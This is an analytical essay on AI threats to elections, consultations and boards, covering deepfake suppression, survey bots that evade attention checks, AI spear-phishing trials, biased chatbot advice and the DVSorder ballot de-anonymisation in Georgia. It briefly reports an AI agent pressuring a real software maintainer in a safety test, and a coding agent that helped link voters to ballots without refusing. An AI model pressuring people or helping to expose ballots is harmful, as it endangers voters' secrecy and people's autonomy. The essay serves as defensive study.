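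Fake accounts still need real readers, and some operations reach them through influencers or news outlets that already have an audience. Steinfeld, in *Russland unter Verdacht*, describes two videos in which a man posing as a former pupil accused Talarico of sexual assault. The analysis firm Graphika judged them very probably fake and attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian network. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, says such networks repeatedly use the same influencers' accounts. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Iranian operation with the invented bylines used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and offered their articles to small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published the articles, so their readers had no suspicious account to notice.

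Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* cites a post-election *New York Times* report that Russian-linked campaigns against Democrats had gained little traction and that Moscow may have been more interested in the French vote. Officials distinguish interference, meaning hacking or tampering with votes, from influence. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as seeing no sign of capability or intent to interfere but "a pretty robust influence environment". Matishak (2026) also reports, in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, that an earlier classified assessment found no evidence of successful interference in 2024. That finding does not establish whether that year's influence campaigns changed any votes.

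### Keeping people at home

An attacker can discourage people from voting by making it seem dangerous or pointless. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, an AI-generated clip shows armed men outside a polling place, with sirens and a caption saying that police have closed it. In the other, a voice message in Spanish, supposedly from the county elections office, warns that people without "verified identification" may face questioning. Such messages can work even on people who only half believe them, because one vote rarely decides an election and even a small risk of violence or arrest may be reason enough to stay away.

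Fabricated scenes of violence have already spread in other settings. After immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, AI-generated images of both deaths circulated within hours. One, showing Pretti on his knees with a gun at his head, appeared in mainstream news media. There is less evidence that fakes affect turnout. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home. The post-election reports by CNA and KPBS describe no comparable case in 2026.

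Such a message can keep both candidates' supporters at home, so an attacker has to aim it at places that favour the opponent. Suppose a neighbourhood with 2,000 voters favours candidate A by 70% to 30%, and a fake warning keeps 5% of them at home. A loses 70 votes and B loses 30, so A's margin shrinks by 40. In the earlier county example, where A leads by 1,200 votes, the attacker would need the same success in 30 such neighbourhoods to erase the lead, but one would be enough in a town election that A leads by 30 votes.

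Some false voting information comes from ordinary AI errors. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on who can vote and when, where and how to do it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, but about two in five respondents to a political consultants' survey had received election details through an AI search summary. The gap is plausible because these summaries appear without anyone asking for them.

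Criminals also send texts claiming that the recipient is not registered to vote, with a link to a fake state registration page. The FBI describes this as a way to steal personal data. It could also prevent people from voting, because an unregistered person who fills in the form may believe that she has registered.

### Surveys and consultations

An election office checks each voter against a list. Many online surveys and public consultations have no such list, so an attacker can add fake participants without having to change anyone's mind.

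Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that AI can pass as a human survey respondent in a 2025 paper, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. Survey firms try to catch bots and careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Westwood built an AI respondent that took on an age, education and set of political views, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks. He calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

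The numbers are small because those polls were close. If 1,500 people answer a poll and candidate A leads by 49% to 48%, A has 735 supporters and B has 720. Sixteen fake respondents, costing 80 cents in total, would put B ahead. The attacker would also have to get them into the polling firm's pool of respondents, and the firm's weighting could make each fake count for more or less. Westwood's test shows that the standard checks fail against a well-built agent, but it did not measure how many agents are already answering surveys. A false lead would not directly change the election result, but it could influence donors, candidates and supporters who are deciding whether to vote. An association that consults its members through an open online poll could be misled more directly.

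Public comments on government rules have been faked on a far larger scale. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The New York attorney general's office found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names. The commission repealed the rules by three votes to two. American agencies have to consider the substance of comments but don't have to follow the majority, so the fakes may not have changed the outcome.

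None of this needed a modern language model. However, many of the 2017 comments were copies or followed a template, which helped investigators find them, and a language model can write each comment differently.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, voted 7–5 against rules meant to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had used an AI-assisted platform called CiviClick to send the agency more than 20,000 comments. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the agency. There were too few replies to show what share of the comments was fake, and the close vote doesn't prove that the comments decided the outcome. A resident who opposes a rule and asks software to draft her letter is still expressing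 her own view, much as she would with a form letter. The agency can't tell such a letter, just by reading it, from a fake one sent in her name without her knowledge.

### Have people overstated the danger?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that AI disinformation still isn't disrupting elections. It notes that the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat in 2024, but that AI had less effect on that year's vote than expected. In 2026, foreign operations found few readers and the party that used AI advertising most did badly, which adds to this case. Cato's explanation is that voters are discerning, and that misinformation makes up a small share of online content and mostly reaches people already inclined to believe it.

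The claim that voters are discerning is doubtful. University studies summarised by Biometric Update find that people identify AI-generated faces, voices and short clips only slightly better than chance. These studies do not refute Cato's conclusion, however, because a person fooled by a clip might still vote as she would have anyway.

A better objection is that the 2026 election was a poor test. The Democrats won by a wide margin, and an effect of half a percentage point would have gone unnoticed in most races, though it could decide a close one. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, adds in CNA that some operations may be discovered only later and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet.

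The calm after the vote may also have owed something to President Trump. *After the Vote*, by the social media monitoring firm Open Measures, describes how thousands of accounts on election day treated real power cuts and machine errors as deliberate sabotage. These rumours faded after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. His later posts casting doubt on voting machines did not revive them on any scale, which suggests that the public mood mattered too.

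Saifuddin Ahmed, the researcher who warned about last-minute falsehoods, thinks the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, because once fakes are common, people can dismiss real evidence as fake. He may be right, but an election result can't confirm it, and surveys so far mostly measure worry. In a University of California, San Diego poll cited by KPBS, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. The 2026 record is good evidence that AI content did not decide the national outcome, but much weaker evidence that it did not decide close local races.

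### Labels, removals and refusals

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a visible or audible disclaimer. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, and some states ban certain material. No general federal law requires disclosure, and bills against misleading AI videos of federal candidates are stuck in committee.

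State laws on AI-made advertising have gaps, and enforcement is slow. Wisconsin's law does not cover federal candidates, as Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* explains. When Democratic candidate Rebecca Cooke demanded that Congressman Derrick Van Orden stop publishing AI videos of her, she could accuse him only of violating the spirit of the law. He kept making AI videos, though he increasingly replaced her with an animated duck with a similar voice. OPB (2026) reports that in July, after congressional candidate Jonathan Lockwood had lost his primary, Oregon was still investigating him over possibly undisclosed AI videos.

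Even a campaign that follows the rules can make a label easy to miss. The label in one of the Paxton campaign's videos of Talarico appeared for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. The advertisement with El-Sayed and the cards carried a disclaimer too. Viewers learn from a label that a scene is artificial, but not whether the accusation behind it is true. The research mentioned earlier also found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Foreign operatives have no reason to label anything. Metadata often disappears when people copy a file from one platform to another, and voters can't rely on a chatbot to spot a fake. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most chatbots failed to identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

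Platforms can remove accounts without waiting for a court, but they usually act after the posts have been up for some time. X deleted early posts of the Talarico accusation videos, but others could have copied them by then. Corrections can also come too late. Ben Colman, whose company sells deepfake detection, says that the notes users attach to misleading posts reach only a small share of those who saw the fake. Neither removals nor corrections reach private messaging groups, where a false warning about a polling place could do much of its harm.

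AI companies can also make their models refuse harmful requests. The Brennan Center found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in text, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse to make images illustrating them, according to a report by China's state news agency Xinhua in The Standard (2026). Companies could close that gap, but they would find it much harder to stop people from using models to write posts for fake participants, because each request looks innocent. Thousands of people have good reason to ask for a short post in favour of a school bond, and a model that refused them all would be useless for ordinary politics.

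A company has a better chance if it looks at everything one customer does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units to monitor harmful content after the US government cut back its own election protection teams in 2025. Monitoring can expose operations like the seven imaginary reporters, but OpenAI reported on them only in October 2026, and their articles had been appearing since July 2025. The units can't see what an operator does with an open model on his own computer. CNA quotes Saifuddin as saying it is too early to judge whether the safeguards worked.

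### Checking that participants are real

Identity checks target fake participants directly. Google already requires political advertisers to verify their identity, which puts the burden on a few organisations that pay for influence. Requiring everyone who comments on a public proposal to show an official document would burden far more people. An employee may not want her name on a complaint about her employer's factory, and an immigrant may not want to give the government his address. Others have no suitable document or cannot manage the upload. The documents also become a target for thieves, and people used to uploading them may be easier to trick with a fake registration page.

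In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues propose a more private option, a digital "personhood credential" that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder uses cryptography to prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing which one. She keeps the same pseudonym each time she uses that site, so she can't register twice. Her pseudonym is different on other sites, so they can't track her by comparing records. Someone still has to check people before issuing credentials, which may shut out those without documents. A holder can also sell access to her credential or paste in AI-written text.

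Consultations can often manage with less checking. An agency could email a confirmation link to every address given. This would expose many comments sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them, but not comments from invented people with working email accounts. The agency could also ask a random sample of commenters whether they wrote their comments. If 30 of 200 say they didn't, about 15% of all the comments are probably fake, give or take five percentage points, assuming everyone in the sample answers. Invented people won't answer, and neither will many real ones, so the agency would have to report those who don't reply separately and not count their comments as genuine.

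## Deceiving or persuading the few people who sign, approve or decide

An attacker can use a fake identity to send a comment to a public agency, but not to vote on a five-member board whose members all know one another, so the attacker must deceive or persuade the real members. They are easy to find, since their names and photographs are usually public, and often their minutes and recorded speeches are too. Because any three members can decide a matter, an attacker can devote far more resources to each one than to an individual voter.

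### The price of three votes

To overturn a 20,000-vote lead in an election, an attacker has to get 10,001 of the leading candidate's supporters to switch to her rival. On the earlier assumptions that 2 in 100 people switch after talking to a chatbot and half of those stay switched until polling day, this takes about a million conversations, which cost £2.8 million at £2.80 each. Split among three directors, the same £2.8 million is more than £900,000 each, enough to pay several people to study one director full-time for a year. If two directors already favour the proposal, the attacker can concentrate on one more.

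How much someone will spend to deceive or persuade a decision-maker depends on what the decision is worth to him. A thief who stands to gain $25 million can pay up to $250,000 for each percentage point that the spending adds to his chance of success without expecting to lose money.

An attacker has to persuade particular people on a board, and a director who becomes suspicious can warn the other four. In an election he can fail with 99 voters out of 100 and still win, and most of the 99 will never know that he tried. Argument alone is unreliable against a board, even though AI has beaten champion debaters at it. Moving a director ten points on a 100-point scale might win her vote if she is undecided, but it doesn't guarantee it. With other directors, the attacker does better by deceiving them about who is asking or what they are approving.

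### Emails written for one reader

An attacker who sends a phishing email poses as a legitimate sender to get the recipient to open a link, hand over a password or install something. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, which used to take skilled work. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of 1,000 AI-written targeted emails at $10 and the time at under two hours. It demonstrated the process with public data on British members of parliament, but nobody sent the emails, so the demonstration did not test whether they would deceive anyone.

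*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of such emails on 101 people, mostly from universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing. An ordinary scam email got 12% of its recipients to click on the link. The rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails produced with some human help. The AI had first searched the web for each target, and what it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the trial doesn't show whether AI matches an expert who has researched one target.

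A much larger trial did make that comparison. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. The rate rose to 10.0% for emails that an AI had personalised, which cost about three cents each, and to 24.2% for emails by a security researcher who spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The researcher wrote to only 100 people, so the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 33%, but even 16% is well above the AI's rate.

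These rates are lower than in the 2024 trial, probably in part because the university had warned its staff a week earlier and told them to delete anything suspicious. The researchers also used modest open models on their own machines and regard their result as a lower bound. But they had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through.

An attacker with only five targets gains little from saving time on each email. He can easily spend seven minutes on each director, so the 24% click rate is the more relevant figure, and weeks of research might raise it. If each of five directors independently had a 24% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one would click would be about 75%.

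In the German trial, the employees with the most public information about them clicked on only about 6% of the personalised emails, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. This result is more encouraging for boards, since directors tend to have long public records. But the difference may be due to the software, because Czybik and colleagues found that their models used the material less directly when they had a lot of it. A human researcher or a better model might not make that mistake.

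Accurate details make a message more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they'd open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth. Participants knew the emails were simulations, so real behaviour may differ. They became suspicious when details were wrong or vague, or when a request came through an unusual channel. If a board publishes its minutes, an attacker can find the correct details there.

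AI can also help catch these emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, examine 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. It detected 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the genuine ones, but 18 is too few to estimate how often it would block a real message from the chair.

Clicking a phishing link may give the attacker access to a director's account, even though the click itself doesn't approve anything. The attacker can then read the papers for the next meeting and write to the other directors as their colleague. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the German trial's researchers work, advises organisations to plan on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

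### Familiar faces and false friends

Early in 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), fraudsters had impersonated everyone else on the call, using video and audio they found on YouTube. The employee was suspicious at first, but Dezeen recounts that he felt reassured because the others "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". Fortune (2024) reports that he made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million.

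The fake colleagues on the call probably mattered as much as the fake chief financial officer. If four colleagues have each looked at a request and see no problem with it, an employee can reasonably take that as evidence that the request is sound. At Arup, the same fraudsters had created all the colleagues who seemed to confirm it. Invented neighbours in an online thread have a similar effect, but an attacker needs dozens of them there, whereas a handful may be enough in a meeting. The case doesn't show how often such calls succeed, since companies have little reason to announce failed attempts.

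Building a relationship under a false identity takes longer, and the Drift thieves spent months on it. According to the law firm Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, they also joined working sessions with the staff and helped fix minor problems. The security firm Mandiant blames the same North Korean group for stealing about $50 million from another cryptocurrency business, Radiant Capital, in October 2024. The attackers had posed as a known contact and sent a malicious file.

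Nobody has measured how often this approach works, and researchers could hardly run a trial that required befriending people under false names for months. AI could reduce the work of writing to signers between meetings, so a team that now cultivates two or three could keep up with dozens. The team would still need people to meet signers at conferences, and real money for deposits like those that made the Drift thieves look like serious customers.

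AI agents can also put pressure on people directly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent pressured a real maintainer of open-source software, who refused.

### Advice that members read before voting

An attacker can sway directors without impersonating anyone, by influencing the AI summaries and drafts they rely on. He might supply the tool, tamper with its instructions, or write a proposal so that AI summaries repeat its best points and leave out the risks. Many directors now use such tools. *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports on a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, partly run by a board-software vendor's institute. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Summarising board papers was among the most common uses.

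*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) reports a survey of 777 board members in Norway. About three-quarters had at least tried AI in their board work, and 40% of those users had used it to read ahead or summarise papers. The researchers, who worked with another board-software firm, treat these figures as an upper bound because people interested in AI were more likely to respond. Among those who named a tool, 91% named ChatGPT, so several members of the same board may be reading summaries from the same system without knowing it.

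Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI for meetings. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed company secretaries and other governance staff at 92 public companies, and 71% of those who answered this question were unsure. About half said they had no AI policy for the board, and only 8% said they expected anyone to review AI output or check it against its sources.

Some investors use AI to prepare shareholder votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped ISS and Glass Lewis, the two big proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote at company meetings. It now relies on an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ, according to Fortune (2026). Private Banker International reports that the platform will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produce recommendations for portfolio managers. Tampering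 or an unnoticed bias in the platform could affect votes at thousands of companies. But proxy advisers already had a similar influence over many investors at once. JPMorgan's decision may make large investors' votes less alike, as long as the others don't all adopt the same system.

The experiment closest to a real budget decision is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly given some chatbots a liberal or conservative bias. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for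 veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the participants were not accountable to a real city.

Members can also absorb a bias from an AI writing assistant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave some of their 1,506 participants an assistant that favoured one side of an argument, and found that it shifted their opinions as well as their text. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people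 who accepted none of the suggested words, and had a stronger effect than a plain list of the same arguments. The second tested warnings before the task and explanations after it, but "nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade within weeks.

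Even without an attacker, AI summaries sometimes change the slant of what they summarise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four older models on news interviews and product reviews. Most of them changed the framing in about 15% of summaries, for instance from neutral to negative, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) covers 27 summarisation models and reports that several language models added a slant more often than human writers did. A slanted summary can affect readers' opinions. In the experiment behind *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than people who saw none. These ordinary errors also make sabotage harder to detect, because a director who notices a slanted summary has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

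Consulting the same AI can make board members think more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports on 1,500 people who made 30 kinds of decisions and could talk to an AI before deciding. The AI's replies tended to favour what each person was already inclined to do, yet the conversations still made people's decisions more similar, by 0.22 standard deviations. This may improve decisions if the advice is good. But boards have several members partly so that they can catch each other's mistakes, and that works less well if they have all consulted the same system.

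### Does expertise protect officials?

Officials and directors have some reason to think they are safer than the people in these experiments. They know their subject, often have staff to check things, and may lose their positions if they make a mistake. They are also wary of handing over decisions. In the Norwegian survey, only 13% were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker. Fisher and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected by the biased chatbots.

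Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that an expert who can spot a bad suggestion may still not notice that her view of the whole problem has shifted. For example, a treasurer might correct every figure in an AI draft and still spend the meeting on the question that the draft raised first. Requarth cites several studies of professionals. German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence let the irrelevant number influence it. Estate agents with years of experience relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did, but unlike the students they mostly denied it. Among 50 professionals reading mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

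None of these studies tested officials who use AI to decide a real case, but they give reason to doubt that experience protects people from a slanted presentation. The evidence on whether knowing about AI helps is mixed. Requarth also cites an experiment in which people who knew more about AI were more confident in their answers to law-school admission questions but worse at judging how well they had done.

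There is even less evidence on accountability. The Arup employee was responsible for company money and became suspicious, but still paid. Fear of blame can make people check more carefully, but it can also make a junior employee reluctant to question what looks like an order from the chief financial officer. Expertise probably protects well against false claims in the expert's own field. It helps much less against a false identity, because a judge or an engineer has no special training in recognising a cloned voice.

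### What committee procedures can stop

If an unusual request arrives by email, phone or video, the recipient can call the supposed sender on a number she already has. This defeats most impersonation, but not if the attacker has also taken over the phone line or altered the number in the directory. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, but only after making the 15 transfers. Boards should require the call before the first payment, with no exception for the chair or for urgent business, since an attacker will pose as the chair, claim urgency, or both. The call confirms only who is asking, so it doesn't help if the real colleague is passing on a lie she believes.

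Meeting in person rules out a cloned voice or face, so it works well for verifying an unusual request from someone the board members have known for years. It can backfire with a new partner, because people come to trust somebody they have met. Crowell notes that North Korean operations at this level use intermediaries whose identities and work histories are usually fictitious and designed to survive background checks. Meeting is also slow and expensive, so a board with members in several countries will require it only above a certain sum. An attacker who learns the limit can split a large request into smaller ones that fall below it.

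Crowell also recommends that signers have complete, independently verified information about what they are authorising. For an attack like the one on Drift, this is more useful than another check on the other party's identity. Someone who understands the transaction without relying on the requester's explanation has to tell the signers plainly what it will do. A small charity may have nobody who can do this for a complicated contract or software.

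Written reasons can reveal a misunderstanding before it does damage. Before any discussion, each member writes a few sentences on what the proposal does and why she supports or opposes it. If two members describe the same transaction differently, the board knows to stop and find out who is right. The method fails if all the members rely on the same forged document, because they will honestly give consistent but wrong reasons. It is also much less useful if AI writes the reasons. In the Norwegian survey, 43% of AI users already drafted communications with it, and the writing experiments suggest that the assistant could change a member's opinion while she writes. A board can ask for rough notes made without AI and before anyone reads a summary, but it can't easily check that members complied.

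A board can also appoint one member to argue against each important proposal, whatever she thinks of it. This makes it easier for others to voice doubts, which could help when several people on a call seem to agree. It may also bring out objections that a one-sided memo has omitted. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works against AI-assisted deception. If the opponent uses the same memo and chatbot as everyone else, she will probably miss the same things. Her colleagues may also discount what she says because they know she has to say it. She therefore needs time and sources of her own, and the board has to let her delay the vote until somebody has answered her questions. Even then, she can only oppose proposals that reach the board, so she would not have heard about a payment request sent to one employee in the finance department.

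## Coercion, vote buying and the loss of the secret ballot

An attacker who can't change a voter's mind can still threaten her or pay her. Both methods depend on finding out afterwards how she voted. If the ballot is secret, a voter who has been threatened or paid can promise to vote as told, vote as she likes and say that she kept her promise. A buyer can't tell whether he got the vote he wanted, so he has little reason to pay.

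This protection works only if voters can't give it up. If a voter could prove how she voted, a coercer would demand the proof and treat a refusal as disobedience. A post on Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog from Princeton, points out that a voter can use a phone to film herself voting. Georgia bans photographing a ballot, and according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office, courts left that ban in place in 2025 and again in January 2026. Such a ban is hard to enforce inside a voting booth, but a photograph of a marked ballot is weak proof if the voter can spoil that ballot afterwards and ask for a new one.

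### What a coercer needs

A coercer needs a voter to target, a threat she will believe and a way to check whether she obeyed. AI makes it easy to research targets, as the phishing trials showed. A coercer could use a similar search to find out where a voter works, whom she lives with and what she would hate her family to know.

A husband, employer or landlord may already have power over a voter, but a stranger has to invent a threat. AI can help him write it in the voter's language, imitate a voice she knows or fabricate a compromising picture. He still has to convince her that he would carry it out, which is difficult if he is threatening thousands of people at once.

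How easily a coercer can check that a voter has obeyed depends on what he demands. In Georgia and most other US states, people can find out whether a neighbour voted, but not how (Springer, 2026, *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*). The secret ballot therefore doesn't protect voters from being ordered not to vote, although the coercer must first identify his opponent's supporters. To enforce a vote for his own candidate, he has to see the ballot or find a record of it.

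Mass coercion is also hard to keep secret, because every target is a possible witness. In the earlier county example, where A leads by 1,200 votes, a coercer would have to make 601 of A's supporters vote for B. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.2%. AI does not improve those odds for the coercer, although a foreign coercer may not care about the police. Coercion inside a family or a small workplace involves far fewer witnesses, and it could still decide a town election.

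Secrecy protects members of a small board much less than voters in a large election. If five members vote in secret and the result is 5–0, everyone knows how everyone voted. A coercer can also threaten to punish a member if the motion fails, regardless of how she voted. Her vote may well decide the result, so she has a reason to obey even if the coercer never sees her ballot. The same threat would hardly influence one voter among 100,000.

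### A shuffle that anyone could undo

When a voter feeds a paper ballot into a scanner, the machine stores an image of the ballot and a cast-vote record, which lists her choices without her name. Many jurisdictions release these records so that outsiders can check the count. They have to hide the order in which people voted, because otherwise anyone who knew that a neighbour was the 17th person to use the scanner could look up the 17th ballot.

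In October 2022, *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) revealed a ballot secrecy flaw in some scanners made by Dominion Voting Systems. The scanners gave each ballot an identification number that looked random but followed a predictable pattern, so anyone with the published records could put the ballots back in the order they were cast, though they couldn't use the flaw to change votes. Parts of 21 states used the scanners, and the researchers found vulnerable data from 11 states.

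*DVSorder*, a peer-reviewed paper published two years later (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), describes how a coercer could use such an order. A husband who votes directly after his wife can learn her place in the sequence from the scanner's public counter. A party's observer can write down everyone who uses the machine. Someone obtained a Georgia county's full-day video of voters at a scanner through a public records request. A willing voter can also tell a buyer her number before the records come out, so that he can check her ballot later.

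Election officials can't detect any of this, because the attacker works on copies of public files. Dominion's corrected software received federal certification in March 2023, but attackers can still exploit records that are already public. Georgia, which uses the equipment statewide, postponed the update until after the 2024 presidential election and still hadn't installed it in 2026.

### The Georgia study

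Max Springer, a Princeton mathematician who studies AI, had no background in security research. He paid $20 for access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs until it reaches a goal. He pointed the agent to the paper on the flaw and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. Within a couple of hours he had a working system for analysing ballots from the state's May 2026 primary. The agent never refused, and it told him which further records it would need to identify voters.

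Springer examined 139 counties. His results differ greatly in how much they reveal about individual voters.

| What he obtained | Records he used | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which ballots were cast | Cast-vote records | 1.52 million ballots in 114 counties |
| Ballots that could belong to only one voter | The same, plus lists of early voters | About 1% of early in-person voters analysed |
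| Probable matches between voters and ballots | The same, plus scanner logs and check-in records | 650 early voters in Heard County and 1,860 at one site in Cherokee County |

The 1.52 million ballots are 98.9% of those cast in person in the 114 counties. But a list of ballots in order contains no names, so someone would have to combine it with other information to learn how anyone voted.

The lists of early voters supply some of that information. Springer's agent used the recovered order to work out which day each ballot was cast, then sorted ballots and voters into small groups. If only one Democrat from a precinct voted early on a given day, the single Democratic ballot from that precinct and day must be hers. If three did, the agent could only narrow each voter's ballot down to three. But if all three ballots show the same choice for governor, a coercer still knows how all three people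 voted in that race.

Springer went further by using the times in the check-in records and scanner logs. He writes that in Heard County the agent matched most of the 650 voters to a specific ballot and the rest "to within a single swap", meaning that two voters' ballots might be switched. He reports the same result for the 1,860 voters at Ball Ground, a busy site in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts the number of voters identified "with fair certainty" across the two counties at more than 2,200. Springer believes he could repeat this in any affected county.

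Jeanne Dufort, who chairs a county Democratic committee in Georgia, also says she matched voters to their primary ballots in one rural county. She says she did it in a few hours, using AI and no technical training, but gives no figures. Her statement appears in Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), which announces a lawsuit in which she is a plaintiff.

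### Doubts about the matches

Ray Lutz, an election-transparency campaigner, argued in *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability* (2022) that the flaw identifies voters only if someone also knows the order in which they scanned their ballots. In a comment under Springer's post, he adds that check-in records don't supply that order. A voter who checks in first may spend ten minutes on her ballot and scan it after the two people behind her. If someone checks in and leaves without voting, every later match could be wrong by one place.

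Checking party and precinct can correct some of these errors, because a voter who asked for a Republican ballot can't have cast a Democratic one. But it can't separate two neighbours who took the same kind of ballot at almost the same time. The matches should therefore be better in a quiet rural office than at a busy site, so Springer's report of equally good results at Ball Ground is surprising.

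Nobody has confirmed the matches either. Springer could ask a few hundred volunteers to write down their votes and compare the answers with his predictions, so Lutz goes too far in saying that he could test the matches only by exposing how a real person voted. Springer reports no test with volunteers, so the error rate is unknown. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that pairing a voter with a ballot still involves a fair amount of guessing.

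Lutz also argues that anyone could identify a lone Democrat without using the flaw, but this is only partly right. Without the recovered order, Springer would have had to compare a ballot with everyone of that party who voted early in the precinct, on any day. The order narrowed the comparison to a single day, so many more ballots matched only one voter.

These objections weaken the claim that ballot secrecy is "entirely lost" in some counties, but a coercer doesn't need a perfect match. Suppose his method correctly tells whether a voter obeyed with probability *a*, and he punishes everyone it marks as disobedient. A voter who disobeys then faces punishment with probability *a*. One who obeys still faces it with probability 1 − *a*, because the method is sometimes wrong. By obeying, she reduces her risk by:

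*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

If the ballot is secret and the coercer can only guess at random whether the voter obeyed, *a* is 0.5 and she gains nothing by obeying. If *a* is 0.9, obeying reduces her risk of punishment by 80 percentage points. Suppose she would pay $500 to vote freely, and he threatens to dismiss her from her job, which would cost her $10,000. Obeying is worthwhile if it reduces her risk by more than 5 points, so his method only has to be right just over 52.5% of the time. A vote buyer needs much better information. If he pays $50 to everyone whom a 90% accurate method marks as obedient, obeying raises the voter's expected payment by only $40. With a 52.5% accurate method, the increase is $2.50.

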